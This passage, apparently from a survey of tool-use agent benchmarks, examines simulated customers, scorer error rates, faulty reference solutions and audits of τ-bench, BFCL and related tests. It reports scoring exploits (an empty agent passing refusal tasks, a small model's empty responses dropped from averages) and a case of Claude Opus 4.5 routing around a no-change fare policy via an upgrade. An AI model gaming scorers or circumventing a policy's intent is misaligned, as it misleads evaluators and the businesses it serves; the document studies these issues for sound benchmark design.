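- An assertion tests the result, for example by checking that the phone has service.

The faults fall into 15 groups of alternatives. A program builds each task by taking at most one fault from each group, then confirms that the assertions hold only after all the solutions are applied. This produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses a selection of 114 with two to nine faults each.

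Nobody has to write the correct end state by hand, which removes a common source of errors in reference answers. But many tasks share the same faults, so the 114 tasks contain fewer than 114 independent problems, as with ComplexFuncBench's templates.

The problems also build on each other. Sending a picture message requires mobile data, which requires a working connection, so the agent may have to fix the connection before it can tell whether anything else is wrong.

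τ²-bench has five kinds of check. It keeps τ-bench's checks of the database and the agent's messages, and adds assertions about the final state, written statements about the conversation (such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"), and a check that the run contains every required call. Each task can use any of these.

The telecom tasks use only assertions about the final state. This lets the agent and customer fix the phone through any sequence of steps, but the assertions check only the conditions written into them. An agent that restored the connection and also moved the customer to a more expensive plan could pass, whereas comparing the whole database would catch the change.

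### What changes when the agent holds all the tools

Barres and colleagues ran each task four times, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. GPT-4.1 as the agent completed 34 percent of the telecom tasks, compared with 74 percent of the retail tasks and 56 percent of the airline tasks. On telecom, o4-mini completed 42 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 percent. All three models are now old, but the experiment that followed is still informative.

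The researchers removed the customer and gave the agent all the functions, including those for the phone. In the ordinary version, GPT-4.1 scored 18 percent lower and o4-mini 25 percent lower. If these are percentage points, as they appear to be, GPT-4.1 completed about 52 percent of the tasks without the customer, and o4-mini about 67 percent.

Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of communicating and coordinating with a user. That probably explains most of it, but without a customer, the agent also received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what counted as success, and there were no customer mistakes to deal with. Serious customer errors occurred in about 6 percent of telecom conversations, so they could explain up to 6 points of GPT-4.1's 18-point difference.

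In another version, the agent still worked with the simulated customer but received the full list of calls that would solve the problem. Both models improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. So working out what to do was hard, in addition to getting the customer to do it.

Agents almost never completed tasks that needed more than seven actions when they had to talk to a simulated customer. These tasks were also hard without the customer. The customer lowered scores by 30–40 points on short tasks and by less than 20 on long ones.

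The customer's personality seemed to matter too. In some tasks the customer was an office worker who was comfortable with phones, in others a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming, and in the rest the customer had no description. Agents tended to do better with the office worker than with the librarian, but did no better with an undescribed customer than with the librarian. Each task had only one of the three, chosen at random, so each was tested on a different set of about 38 tasks, and some of the variation may come from the tasks. Running every task with every personality would separate the effect of the personality from that of the task.

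### How often the customer is at fault

Two annotators read each of 200 conversations between a GPT-4.1 agent and a GPT-4.1 customer. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

| Tasks | Conversations | With a critical error | With only harmless errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the phone. The drop in the overall error rate, from 40 percent in retail to 16 percent in telecom, is convincing, but critical errors fell only from six conversations to three, which is too few to be convincing.

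These figures are hard to reconcile with τ-bench's 2 to 4 percent. GPT-4.1 failed about 44 percent of the airline tasks and 26 percent of the retail tasks. If every critical error led to a failure, customers caused roughly 30 percent of the airline failures and 46 percent of the retail ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed retail runs with simulated customers and attributed a similar share, 40 percent, to the customer.

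Better agents explain part of the difference. If customer errors ruin 13 percent of conversations, they cause about a fifth of the failures of an agent that fails 63 percent of the time, as GPT-4o did in τ-bench's test, but most of the failures of an agent that fails 20 percent of the time. A fifth is still far more than 4 percent, so the two teams probably also used different criteria for blaming a failure on the customer. Customer errors matter more as agents improve, because they limit the highest possible score.

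### τ³-bench: a bank, a phone line and clearer instructions

Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. Its new text domain is a bank with 698 internal documents on 21 kinds of product. The agent has to search them for the relevant policy, and sometimes for functions that only the documents mention. To handle a disputed payment, for instance, the agent might have to find the rules, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Sierra scores these tasks by their effect on the database.

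When the banking tasks were released, GPT-5.2 had the best score, about 25 percent. It reached only 40 percent when given exactly the documents it needed, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty.

The other addition is a customer who speaks. *τ-Voice* gives its customers different accents and calling conditions, such as a noisy coffee shop or a bad phone line. Testers can adjust how readily customers interrupt the agent or lose patience with a silence. The simulation doesn't have to run in real time, so a slow but capable model can play the customer.

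Realistic calls lowered voice agents' success rates from 31–51 percent to 26–38 percent. The most common obstacle was identifying the customer. If the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, it couldn't open the account, and everything that depended on the account failed.

τ³-bench also made the older customers more predictable. According to Sierra's code page, its more than 75 task corrections include clearer instructions and missing fallback behaviours, which tell the customer what to do if the agent can't grant the first request. Without a fallback, the customer model has to improvise, and two runs can end with different but equally sensible outcomes.

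### The same agent with seven customers

Jain and Sandhu used this newer version for their comparison. The table shows GPT-5.5's success rate with each customer, in percent. The last column is the share of conversations in which the customer followed every instruction that applied.

| Model playing the customer | Telecom | Airline | Retail | Banking | Followed every instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
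| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.5 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 45.4 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 45.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 44.3 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 43.3 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.3 | 88.0 | 72.8 | 43.8 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.7 | 80.0 | 71.9 | 41.2 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 | 45.4 | 59.9 |

Much of the spread comes from one customer, GPT-5.4 mini. Without it, the range of GPT-5.5's average score falls from 15 points to less than 8. The retail scores would still differ by almost 17 points, more than many gaps between competing agents. Each task ran only once per customer, so differences of a few points mean little, particularly on the 50 airline tasks.

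Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller effect with GPT-4o as the agent. It completed 67.0 percent of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations between 1 and 4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have followed its customer instructions better, or it may have seen the published tasks during training.

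To measure how well the customers followed their instructions, Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 write four to eight pass-or-fail criteria for most tasks, each based on a specific passage in the instructions. The same model then graded the conversations. A conversation counted as faithful only if the customer met every criterion.

By this measure, the customer broke an instruction in 24.4 percent of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. The most common fault was revealing information before the agent asked for it. This lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 points on average, and the rate rose about as often as it fell. Abandoning or changing the goal was less than a third as common but lowered success by 52 points.

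Talkative customers made the task easier, though the score stayed the same. When they revealed too much and the agent succeeded, the agent made about one fewer function call per conversation. An agent that is bad at asking questions would benefit most from such a customer, and the success rate wouldn't show it.

The ranking of the customers depends on how much this fault counts. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria about revealing information, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 4 26B fell from fourth to last. One of the two researchers checked a small sample of the criteria and grades, but nobody has compared them with independent human judgments. The grades are better evidence that simulated customers often break their instructions than that any one model plays the customer best.

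A more expensive model isn't necessarily a better simulated customer. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, followed every instruction in 84.5 percent of conversations at about 2 cents each, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 77.8 percent at 18 cents each.

### The latest scores

The banking scores have risen quickly since March 2026. According to Barres, the best result had reached 37.4 percent by May. At the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5.

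Artificial Analysis doesn't list the customer model or the number of trials beside these scores. If it used all 97 banking tasks, it would have needed at least five trials to get these three percentages. The top three scores are less than one task apart, so their order isn't meaningful.

Jain and Sandhu's September 2026 results for the older domains are useful because Jain and Sandhu name the simulated customer and give the number of trials, one per task. GPT-5.5 scored up to 96.5 percent in telecom, 92.0 in airline and 88.6 in retail, but each score is the best of seven results with different customers.

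GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* with 80.0 percent on 20 November 2026. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model providers, uses the same simulated customer for every model. It runs the benchmark to find faulty providers rather than the most capable model, so first place doesn't mean GPT-5.1 is the best agent available.

Scores from different sources often rely on different models to play the customer. According to Steel.dev's *tau bench* tracker, entries it took from the official leaderboard used GPT-5.2. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training smaller models, used Claude Opus 4.6.

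*MAD-OPD* also excluded crashed conversations from its success rate, and accepted a test run if at least 90 percent of conversations finished. If 10 percent of conversations crash and an agent succeeds in 60 percent of the rest, it has succeeded in only 54 percent overall. Some crashes came from badly formed function calls, which can be the agent's fault.

### People in the customer's place

In the largest comparison so far, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. Three separate groups covered all the tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent for both the human customers and 31 simulated ones.

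GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. With most of the general-purpose models as the customer, it scored higher, up to 77.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The simulated customers gave more details at once, complained less and were far more polite than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 percent of its messages were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15.3 percent and 29 percent for people.

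To compare a model's rate *M* with the human rate *H*, they calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*)

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3, or about 48. Zhou and colleagues combined many such measures with the agent's success rates and customers' ratings of it into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The behavioural measures compare averages, so a model could do well on them without reproducing how much people differ.

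Making a model behave more like a person was difficult. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a description based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which brought results closer to those of the groups the simulation had represented worst.

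**The score also depends on who the customer is.** Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points, though one of the two dialect groups in that age range had only 22 people. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

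A single simulated customer can't reveal a gap like this, because it has only one way of writing. Missing the gap seems more serious than a score that is a few points too high, since a company could deploy an agent without knowing that it serves some customers much worse than others.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates success on hard tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks GPT-4o never completed in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed. With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on the hardest tasks.

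Part of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. A task that the agent completes 20 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of producing no successes in five runs. The agent therefore probably failed some of the "0 percent" tasks by chance, and would have done better on them in new runs with any customer. Fresh simulated runs of the same 18 tasks would show how much of the difference is real. The dialect gap doesn't have this problem, because both groups worked from the same pool of tasks.

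**People playing customers are also an imperfect standard.** When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people, they blamed the customer alone for 62 percent, compared with 40 percent in the simulated conversations. A participant who misreads the instructions and asks for the wrong refund fails the task, whereas a real customer who asks for that refund wants it. The 14-point gap that Zhou and colleagues found may therefore come partly from participants who strayed from the script, as well as from simulated customers that were too easy to serve.

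Four models trained to imitate people gave GPT-5.2 lower scores than real people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to these four models' trouble with complex instructions. That is plausible, but it also means that a lower score alone doesn't show that a simulated customer is more realistic.

### Repeatability and the case for a script

BFCL's scripted user avoids all these problems and adds no variation between runs. It costs nothing, can't omit an instruction, and can't be withdrawn by a vendor. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of τ-bench's early agents, but its maker had withdrawn it in October 2025. A benchmark that uses a commercial model as its simulated customer can lose that model in the same way.

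A script works well when the request is complete from the start, as in ComplexFuncBench. No reasonable question from the agent would change the task, so a simulated customer would add cost and errors without testing anything new. Scripts also help developers check whether a small change to an agent broke something, because even a modest drop in the score is easier to trace to the change.

The script can't answer questions, so it fails when the right action is to ask one. Much of customer service is getting information or permission and then acting on it, and for that work a simulated customer is worth using despite its errors.

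There are ways to get some of both. CAREFUL-Bench answers BFCL's questions with a fixed set of rules, and τ²-bench bases the customer's reports on a simulated phone. A tester can also use an open model as the customer, keep a copy so it stays available, and reduce the randomness of its replies, though the model's habits still affect the score.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people play the customer in a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. This is much cheaper than replacing the simulation, and it addresses the most important gap in the evidence. The ranking could be right even if the scores were too high, for example if an easy simulated customer raised every agent's score by 10 points.

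But customers probably don't affect all agents equally. AgentNoiseBench's confusing customers, for example, lowered Qwen3-Max's score more than o3's. The studies that swapped the customer each reported success rates for a single agent, so they can't show how often a different customer would change which agent ranks first. Running several agents with several customers on the same tasks would show this.

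## How often do the scorers give the wrong verdict?

A simulated customer can spoil a run before scoring begins. The scorer can also fail a good run (a false negative) or pass a bad one (a false positive). To find these scoring errors, people have to read the runs and judge them independently.

### What three experts found in 496 runs

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) reports an audit of the official verdicts on 496 runs. Three experts read each run's request, calls, results, changes to the data and final answer, decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted, and settled any disagreements among themselves. Their verdict differed from the official one on 92 runs, or 18.5 percent.

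| Benchmark | Main method of scoring | Agent | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | AST matching and simulated state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-bench, retail | Final database and statements about the conversation | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

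MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench test agents on large collections of functions from many different services. BFCL v4 still includes version 3's multi-turn tasks.

The 18.5 percent is an average over four very different benchmarks, so the separate rates are more useful, though each comes from a single agent. An agent that fails often gives the scorer more chances to reject a good run by mistake, and an agent with unusual habits may run into faults that others avoid. BFCL's rate is twice τ²-bench's, but part of that gap could come from the difference between the two agents, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi-K2.6. The samples are also modest, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 15 to 26 percent for BFCL and 6 to 17 percent for τ²-bench.

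Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-bench, eight were false negatives and three were false positives. Correcting them would add a net five passes, so the official score was about 4.5 points too low. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't give this split for BFCL, so its score could be up to 20 points too low or too high. Of the 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks they do break down, the scorer failed 25, including 20 because the final state differed from the reference. Some of the 20 were real failures, in which the agent had left out a required action. In others, the difference was a punctuation mark or data unrelated to the request, or the agent would have corrected the mistake later. The paper doesn't give the number of each.

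The review took 89 hours, an average of 10.8 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it on average, which isn't long for a conversation with many calls. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed before they settled their differences, so it's hard to know how many of the 92 cases were clear-cut.

The result also depends on what counts as success. The experts checked whether the user got what they wanted, and found only three false positives in τ²-bench. Cao and colleagues also required the agent to follow the shop's policy and report everything accurately, and they rejected 27 to 78 percent of τ-bench's passes.

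Vaghasiya and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because they also present a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which checks the end state with fixed rules and uses an LLM judge only for matters such as tone. They report that its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5 percent, against 80 percent for BFCL. But the experts judged 365 of those 420 runs successful, so a scorer that passed everything would have matched them 87 percent of the time. Vaghasiya and colleagues caution that the tasks and models differ too much for a controlled comparison. These are good reasons to check their criticisms of the other benchmarks against individual cases, though none of them makes the criticisms wrong.

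### A wrong total and a disputed transfer

In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, at 402 and 306 dollars. Kimi-K2.6 answered 708 dollars, made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state. It failed because the scorer required the text "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights.

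Vaghasiya and colleagues are right about the error, but they wrongly list this as a retail task, since the shop doesn't sell flights. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, independently reports the same error, lists it under airline task 7 and corrects the total to 708 dollars. Most of the 112 audited runs must still be retail, because there are only 50 airline tasks, but the mislabeling makes the count of 11 a little less certain.

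A faulty reference like this one can also produce a false positive. An agent that mistakenly added up all the reservations would answer $1,628 and pass.

The other case is less clear. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return function. The run passed because the reference also leaves the database unchanged. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this as a false positive, but whoever wrote the reference presumably thought that no return should go through. The policy may have ruled the return out, in which case a transfer might have been acceptable, and the paper doesn't explain why it wasn't. The case does show that the database looks the same whether the agent explains a refusal, hands the customer over or ignores the request.

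### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness with an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 19 of the 50 original airline tasks (38 percent) and 6 percent of the retail tasks. GPT-4o had scored about 35 percent on the airline tasks.

The empty agent passes tasks where the right response is to refuse, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a sound benchmark:

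- **Task validity** means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is supposed to test.
- **Outcome validity** means that the scorer passes a run if, and only if, the agent completed the task.

They class the empty agent's success as a failure of task validity, because it needed no knowledge of the airline's rules.

An agent that takes part in the conversation can fail these tasks by giving in to the customer, so they do test something, and a pass can be deserved. GPT-4o must have failed some of them, or it would have scored at least 38 percent. But a single airline percentage is hard to interpret, because an agent that refuses everything and an agent that helps well can get similar scores. Reporting the refusal tasks separately from the tasks that need a change would solve this. Liu and Han did something similar for BFCL by separating complete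 requests from incomplete ones.

These tasks are still common. *Veritas* (2026), a paper about building checkers for agent tasks (unconnected to Tool-Veritas), counts 24 τ²-bench airline tasks whose reference makes no change to the database, nearly half of the airline total. Some of the 24 may also require the agent to state a particular fact.

### What happens when people correct the tasks

In *SABER* (2025), Cuadron, Yu and colleagues reviewed all of τ-bench's tasks by hand. They estimate that a perfect agent could score only about 70 percent on the airline tasks and 92 percent on the retail tasks because some reference solutions were wrong. In one airline task, the reference solution gave the customer a 150-dollar certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the reservation, which this customer didn't want to do.

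They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions too vague. For example, an instruction might tell the customer to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has two and the scorer accepts only one.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and ran three models on both versions. The scores, in percent, are averages of three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
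|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

Correcting the airline tasks moved GPT-5 from last place to first. The three models' original scores were so close that their order could have been due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3 on the corrected tasks. The faulty tasks had obscured most of the difference between these two models.

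Removing wrong verdicts accounts for only part of GPT-5's 33.6-point gain. Cuadron and colleagues also extended the customers' instructions and clarified the policy, which may have made some tasks easier. To separate the two effects, someone could rescore the original runs of the tasks where only the reference was wrong.

Faulty tasks can also mislead researchers who use a benchmark to test an improvement. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard that, among other things, asks the user to confirm before the agent changes anything. It raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. Qwen3's gain was larger on the corrected tasks, at 19.7 points compared with 14.0 on the originals.

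Princeton used this work to prepare a cleaner airline set of 26 tasks. Its *Benchmark* page lists the reasons for leaving out the other 24, including references with the wrong passenger details, references that cancel flights against the policy, and requests that are impossible because their dates have passed.

Sierra included many of Amazon's corrections in τ³-bench in March 2026, along with others from users of the benchmark, including several from Anthropic. A company has more reason to investigate a task that its own model fails than one that its model passes by mistake, so corrections from companies testing their own models will tend to remove false negatives.

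### Faults that remained

In October 2026, Yano and colleagues still found 18 invalid tasks, 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks. They seem to have started from the March release, since they score retail conversations with an LLM judge, which that release introduced. One reference solution books a 7.5-hour flight for a customer who wants a journey of three hours or less. Another requires an exchange that the database makes impossible.

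A small number of faulty tasks can account for most of a strong model's failures. Yano and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on each English airline task. It passed 95.1 percent of its runs on the 41 tasks they later left unchanged and 27.8 percent on the six faulty tasks they repaired. Those six, about an eighth of the tasks, produced 13 of the 19 failures.

The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers looked for faults mainly in tasks that another model, GLM-5.2, had failed at least twice in three runs, so the six tasks may also have been harder than average. But GPT-5.6 Sol passed 77.8 percent of its runs on the repaired versions, even though these were in Japanese and it scored lower in Japanese than in English on the 41 sound airline tasks. The small open model gpt-oss-20b, however, passed fewer runs on the repaired tasks than on the originals.

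People who correct tasks can disagree about the right answer. Cuadron and colleagues read the shop's policy as forbidding a customer to exchange an item for an identical one, and corrected a reference that included such an exchange. Yano and colleagues decided that the policy had no such rule, and changed three tasks that expected the agent to refuse these exchanges so that they allowed them. The two teams may have had different versions of the policy. If not, an agent that handles every such request the same way will pass under one team's corrections and fail under the other's.

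Corrections also make scores from different dates hard to compare. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March release changed some reference calls and customer instructions without renumbering the tasks. In the retail tasks, it also replaced the text search for required facts with statements that an LLM judge checks, though only 40 of the 114 tasks have such statements. "Retail task 20" may therefore differ between two papers that both report τ²-bench results.

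### Runs that disappear from the average

Some wrong scores come from the way a benchmark averages its results. Yano and colleagues found that the current τ-bench software treats an empty response or a badly formed call as a technical fault. It retries up to three times, then leaves the run out of the average if the fault persists.

That is reasonable for a network failure, but these faults usually come from the agent. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty response and still scored 93.3 percent. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, its airline score fell to 28.7 percent and its telecom score fell from 98.7 to 52.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores changed by no more than 3.2 points in any of the three areas, which is small enough to be normal variation between runs.

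The error matters most to people choosing a small model to run cheaply on their own computers. They would have seen a 4-billion-parameter model ranked above every other tested model on the airline tasks. Publishing the number of runs behind each average can guard against this.

### Functions that don't do what they advertise

A scorer that compares end states relies on the simulated functions to change the data correctly. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang tested that assumption in September 2026 in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* They wrote small tests of the behavior stated in each function's description, ran the function in a fresh copy of the service, and compared the data before and after. They audited 34 functions in four benchmarks, including 19 from τ²-bench, and confirmed seven defects.

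Two of the defects are in τ²-bench. One function adds mobile data to a customer's line. Its description says that the line must be active, but a programmer had disabled the code that enforces this. When the researchers requested 40 GB on a suspended line, the function added the data and created an $80 bill. The other function cancels a flight reservation but doesn't free the seats. The code contains a message about this, but the agent never sees it. The researchers treat this as the lesser defect because the function's description doesn't say that it frees the seats.

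Neither defect affects the reference runs, because none of them adds data to a suspended line or cancels a flight booked earlier in the same run. An agent that takes a different route could still encounter either defect.

To test how the scorer handles such runs, Bellibatlu and colleagues built some by hand. They took the 1,120 generated telecom tasks whose reference adds data, and inserted a call to suspend the line just before that step and a call to resume it just after. The scorer gave full marks to all 1,120 runs, even though the function should have refused to add data while the line was suspended. When they repaired the function so that it did refuse, the scorer failed all 1,120.

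The researchers chose how many runs to build, so the 1,120 doesn't show how often real agents do this. It is also far more than the 114 telecom tasks τ²-bench normally uses. A sensible agent has little reason to suspend a line while adding data, so the effect on published scores is probably small.

The audit probably missed other defects. When the researchers planted 51 faults in real functions from the benchmarks, their checker found 11. It also couldn't test 96 of the 180 promises it had for τ²-bench.

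The most serious case was in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent requests a change to a record, the benchmark returns a success message without making the change, and the scorer accepts that message as evidence. The success rate for these tasks therefore measures only whether the agent wrote a suitable request. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplified setup.

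### A solution that the reference didn't foresee

Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench airline task because it found a way for a customer to change a basic economy flight. The policy doesn't allow such changes, and the reference solution is to refuse. But the policy lets passengers switch cabins, and tickets in the other cabins allow flight changes, so the model worked out that the customer could upgrade first and then change the flight. Anthropic describes this as a better solution for the user than the reference.

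Whether the verdict was wrong depends on what the airline meant to forbid. If it meant to forbid only direct changes to the cheapest tickets, the model found a legitimate option and the scorer was wrong to fail it. If the airline wanted no changes to those tickets by any route, the model got around the policy and the verdict was right. When Anthropic explicitly ruled out indirect routes in the policy, the model stopped using the upgrade. This suggests the original wording was at fault, although Anthropic has an interest in a favourable reading of its own model's behaviour.

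Cases like this will probably become more common as agents improve, because they will more often find outcomes that the annotators missed.

### When the judge writes new criteria each time

An LLM judge can accept solutions that nobody foresaw, but its verdicts can change from one run to the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with an average of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two companies using the same model could therefore publish scores about 19 points apart if one reported its best run and the other its worst.

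LiveMCPBench's default scorer uses a language model twice for each task, first to list the key points a good run should cover, based on the request, and then to judge the run against that list. Because the model writes a new list each time, the same run can face stricter criteria in one scoring than in another. People have written out the steps for each task, but the scorer uses these only if the model fails to produce a list. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is also weaker than the one the LiveMCPBench paper recommends.

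However, the agent also started afresh each time, so the 19 points combine its inconsistency with the judge's, as Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge. A cleaner experiment would score one fixed set of runs many times with new criteria each time, then many times with the same criteria.

The size of the variation is itself a clue. Suppose that each task's result varied independently of the others. With an average of 69.4 percent on 95 tasks, the standard deviation of the score could then be at most

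√(0.694 × 0.306 ÷ 95) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points, and it would be smaller if some tasks were reliably easy or hard. The actual figure was 5.4 points. Some runs may therefore have been better or worse throughout, for example because a service was down that day, though 23 runs are too few to be sure.

The judges in ComplexFuncBench and τ³-bench's retail tasks should give more consistent verdicts, because the first compares an agent's call with a fixed reference call and the second checks fixed statements. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and repeated runs wouldn't reveal that.

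### Which way each error pushes the score

Most causes of wrong verdicts lower a good agent's score, but a few raise the score of an agent that does little or fails in a particular way.

| Cause | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | "1628" in place of 708 dollars | Too low for agents that are right, too high for any that make the same mistake |
| Vague instructions | "The credit card", when the customer has two | Usually too low, with more variation between runs |
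| A valid solution that the reference lacks | An upgrade followed by a flight change | Too low, especially for capable agents |
| Too literal a comparison | A punctuation mark in BFCL's simulated state, or "unit" for "units" in AST matching | Too low |
| Too little checked | An empty agent on refusal tasks, or the unrequested destructive calls that CAREFUL-Bench counts | Too high |
| A defective function | Mobile data for a suspended line | Too high on the runs built to test it |
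| Runs left out of the average | Empty responses from Qwen3.5-4B | Too high, mainly for small models |
| An unstable LLM judge | New criteria for every run | Either way |

These errors don't simply cancel out. If *t* is an agent's true success rate, *f* is the share of its good runs that the scorer fails and *g* is the share of its bad runs that the scorer passes, then

official score = *t*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*)*g*

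Suppose *f* and *g* are both 10 percent. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent would score 82, and one with a true rate of 60 percent would score 58. The errors lower the better agent's score by 8 points and the other's by only 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24. The same error rates would raise the score of an agent with a true rate of 20 percent to 26.

False negatives therefore matter more as agents improve, because there are more good runs to reject. A perfect agent would score 1 − *f*, so wrong references could limit it to about 70 percent on the original airline tasks. The formula gives only a rough idea of the effect on rankings, since *f* and *g* can differ between agents. For example, Qwen3.5-4B gained far more from the missing runs than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

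These rates are not yet known for ComplexFuncBench or C³-Bench. Neither of the 2026 audits covers them, and there seems to be no comparable audit of either. Both papers include at least one doubtful reference among their examples (a hotel stay with the wrong departure date and a map marker at an impossible latitude), so there is no reason to assume that these benchmarks have fewer errors than τ-bench or BFCL. At the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts, reviewing 200 runs of each would take about 36 hours, which would be enough to distinguish a 5 percent error rate from a 20 percent one.

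## Would the four benchmarks give the same agent the same verdict?

Suppose a user writes, "Please cancel booking 2047, tell Priya I'm not coming on Friday, and let me know what refund I'll get." One function cancels a booking and returns the refund, which is 180 dollars, and another sends messages. The reference has one call to each, with "I'm not coming on Friday" as the message text.

BFCL has functions for both parts of this request. ComplexFuncBench's functions can't cancel anything, and τ-bench's agents can't write to a customer's colleagues. The table therefore applies each benchmark's rules to an imaginary task and assumes the service stores the text of every message. "Open" means that the rules alone don't determine the verdict.

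### Six ways to handle one request

| What the agent does | BFCL v3 | ComplexFuncBench | C³-Bench | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking first, though it doesn't need to | Pass | Open | Fail | Pass |
| Sends the message before it cancels | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Writes "I won't be coming on Friday" | Fail | Open, probably pass | Open | Fail |
| Asks "Shall I go ahead?" before doing anything | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass, if it then acts |
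| Makes both calls but reports a refund of 150 dollars | Pass | Pass, with a lower answer score | Open, probably pass | Open |
| Mistypes the booking number, gets an error and corrects it | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The four benchmarks would give the same verdict only on the order of the calls. Either order is valid under all four because neither call depends on the other, though C³-Bench would also show that the agent could have saved a step by making the two calls together.

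Only C³-Bench fails the agent for both the extra lookup and the corrected mistake, because its tree ends a run at the first call that isn't on a valid path. BFCL and τ-bench check the state after the calls, and neither a lookup nor a rejected cancellation changes it. ComplexFuncBench returns an error message for the lookup, so its verdict depends on whether the agent continues after the error.

The last row would change if the mistyped number belonged to another real booking. In BFCL and τ-bench, the agent would cancel the wrong booking and fail. ComplexFuncBench returns an error message for any call that isn't equivalent to a reference call, so the agent could try again and pass. That rule does little harm in a benchmark made of searches, but it would be a bad rule for cancellations, because a real service would cancel the wrong booking without returning an error.

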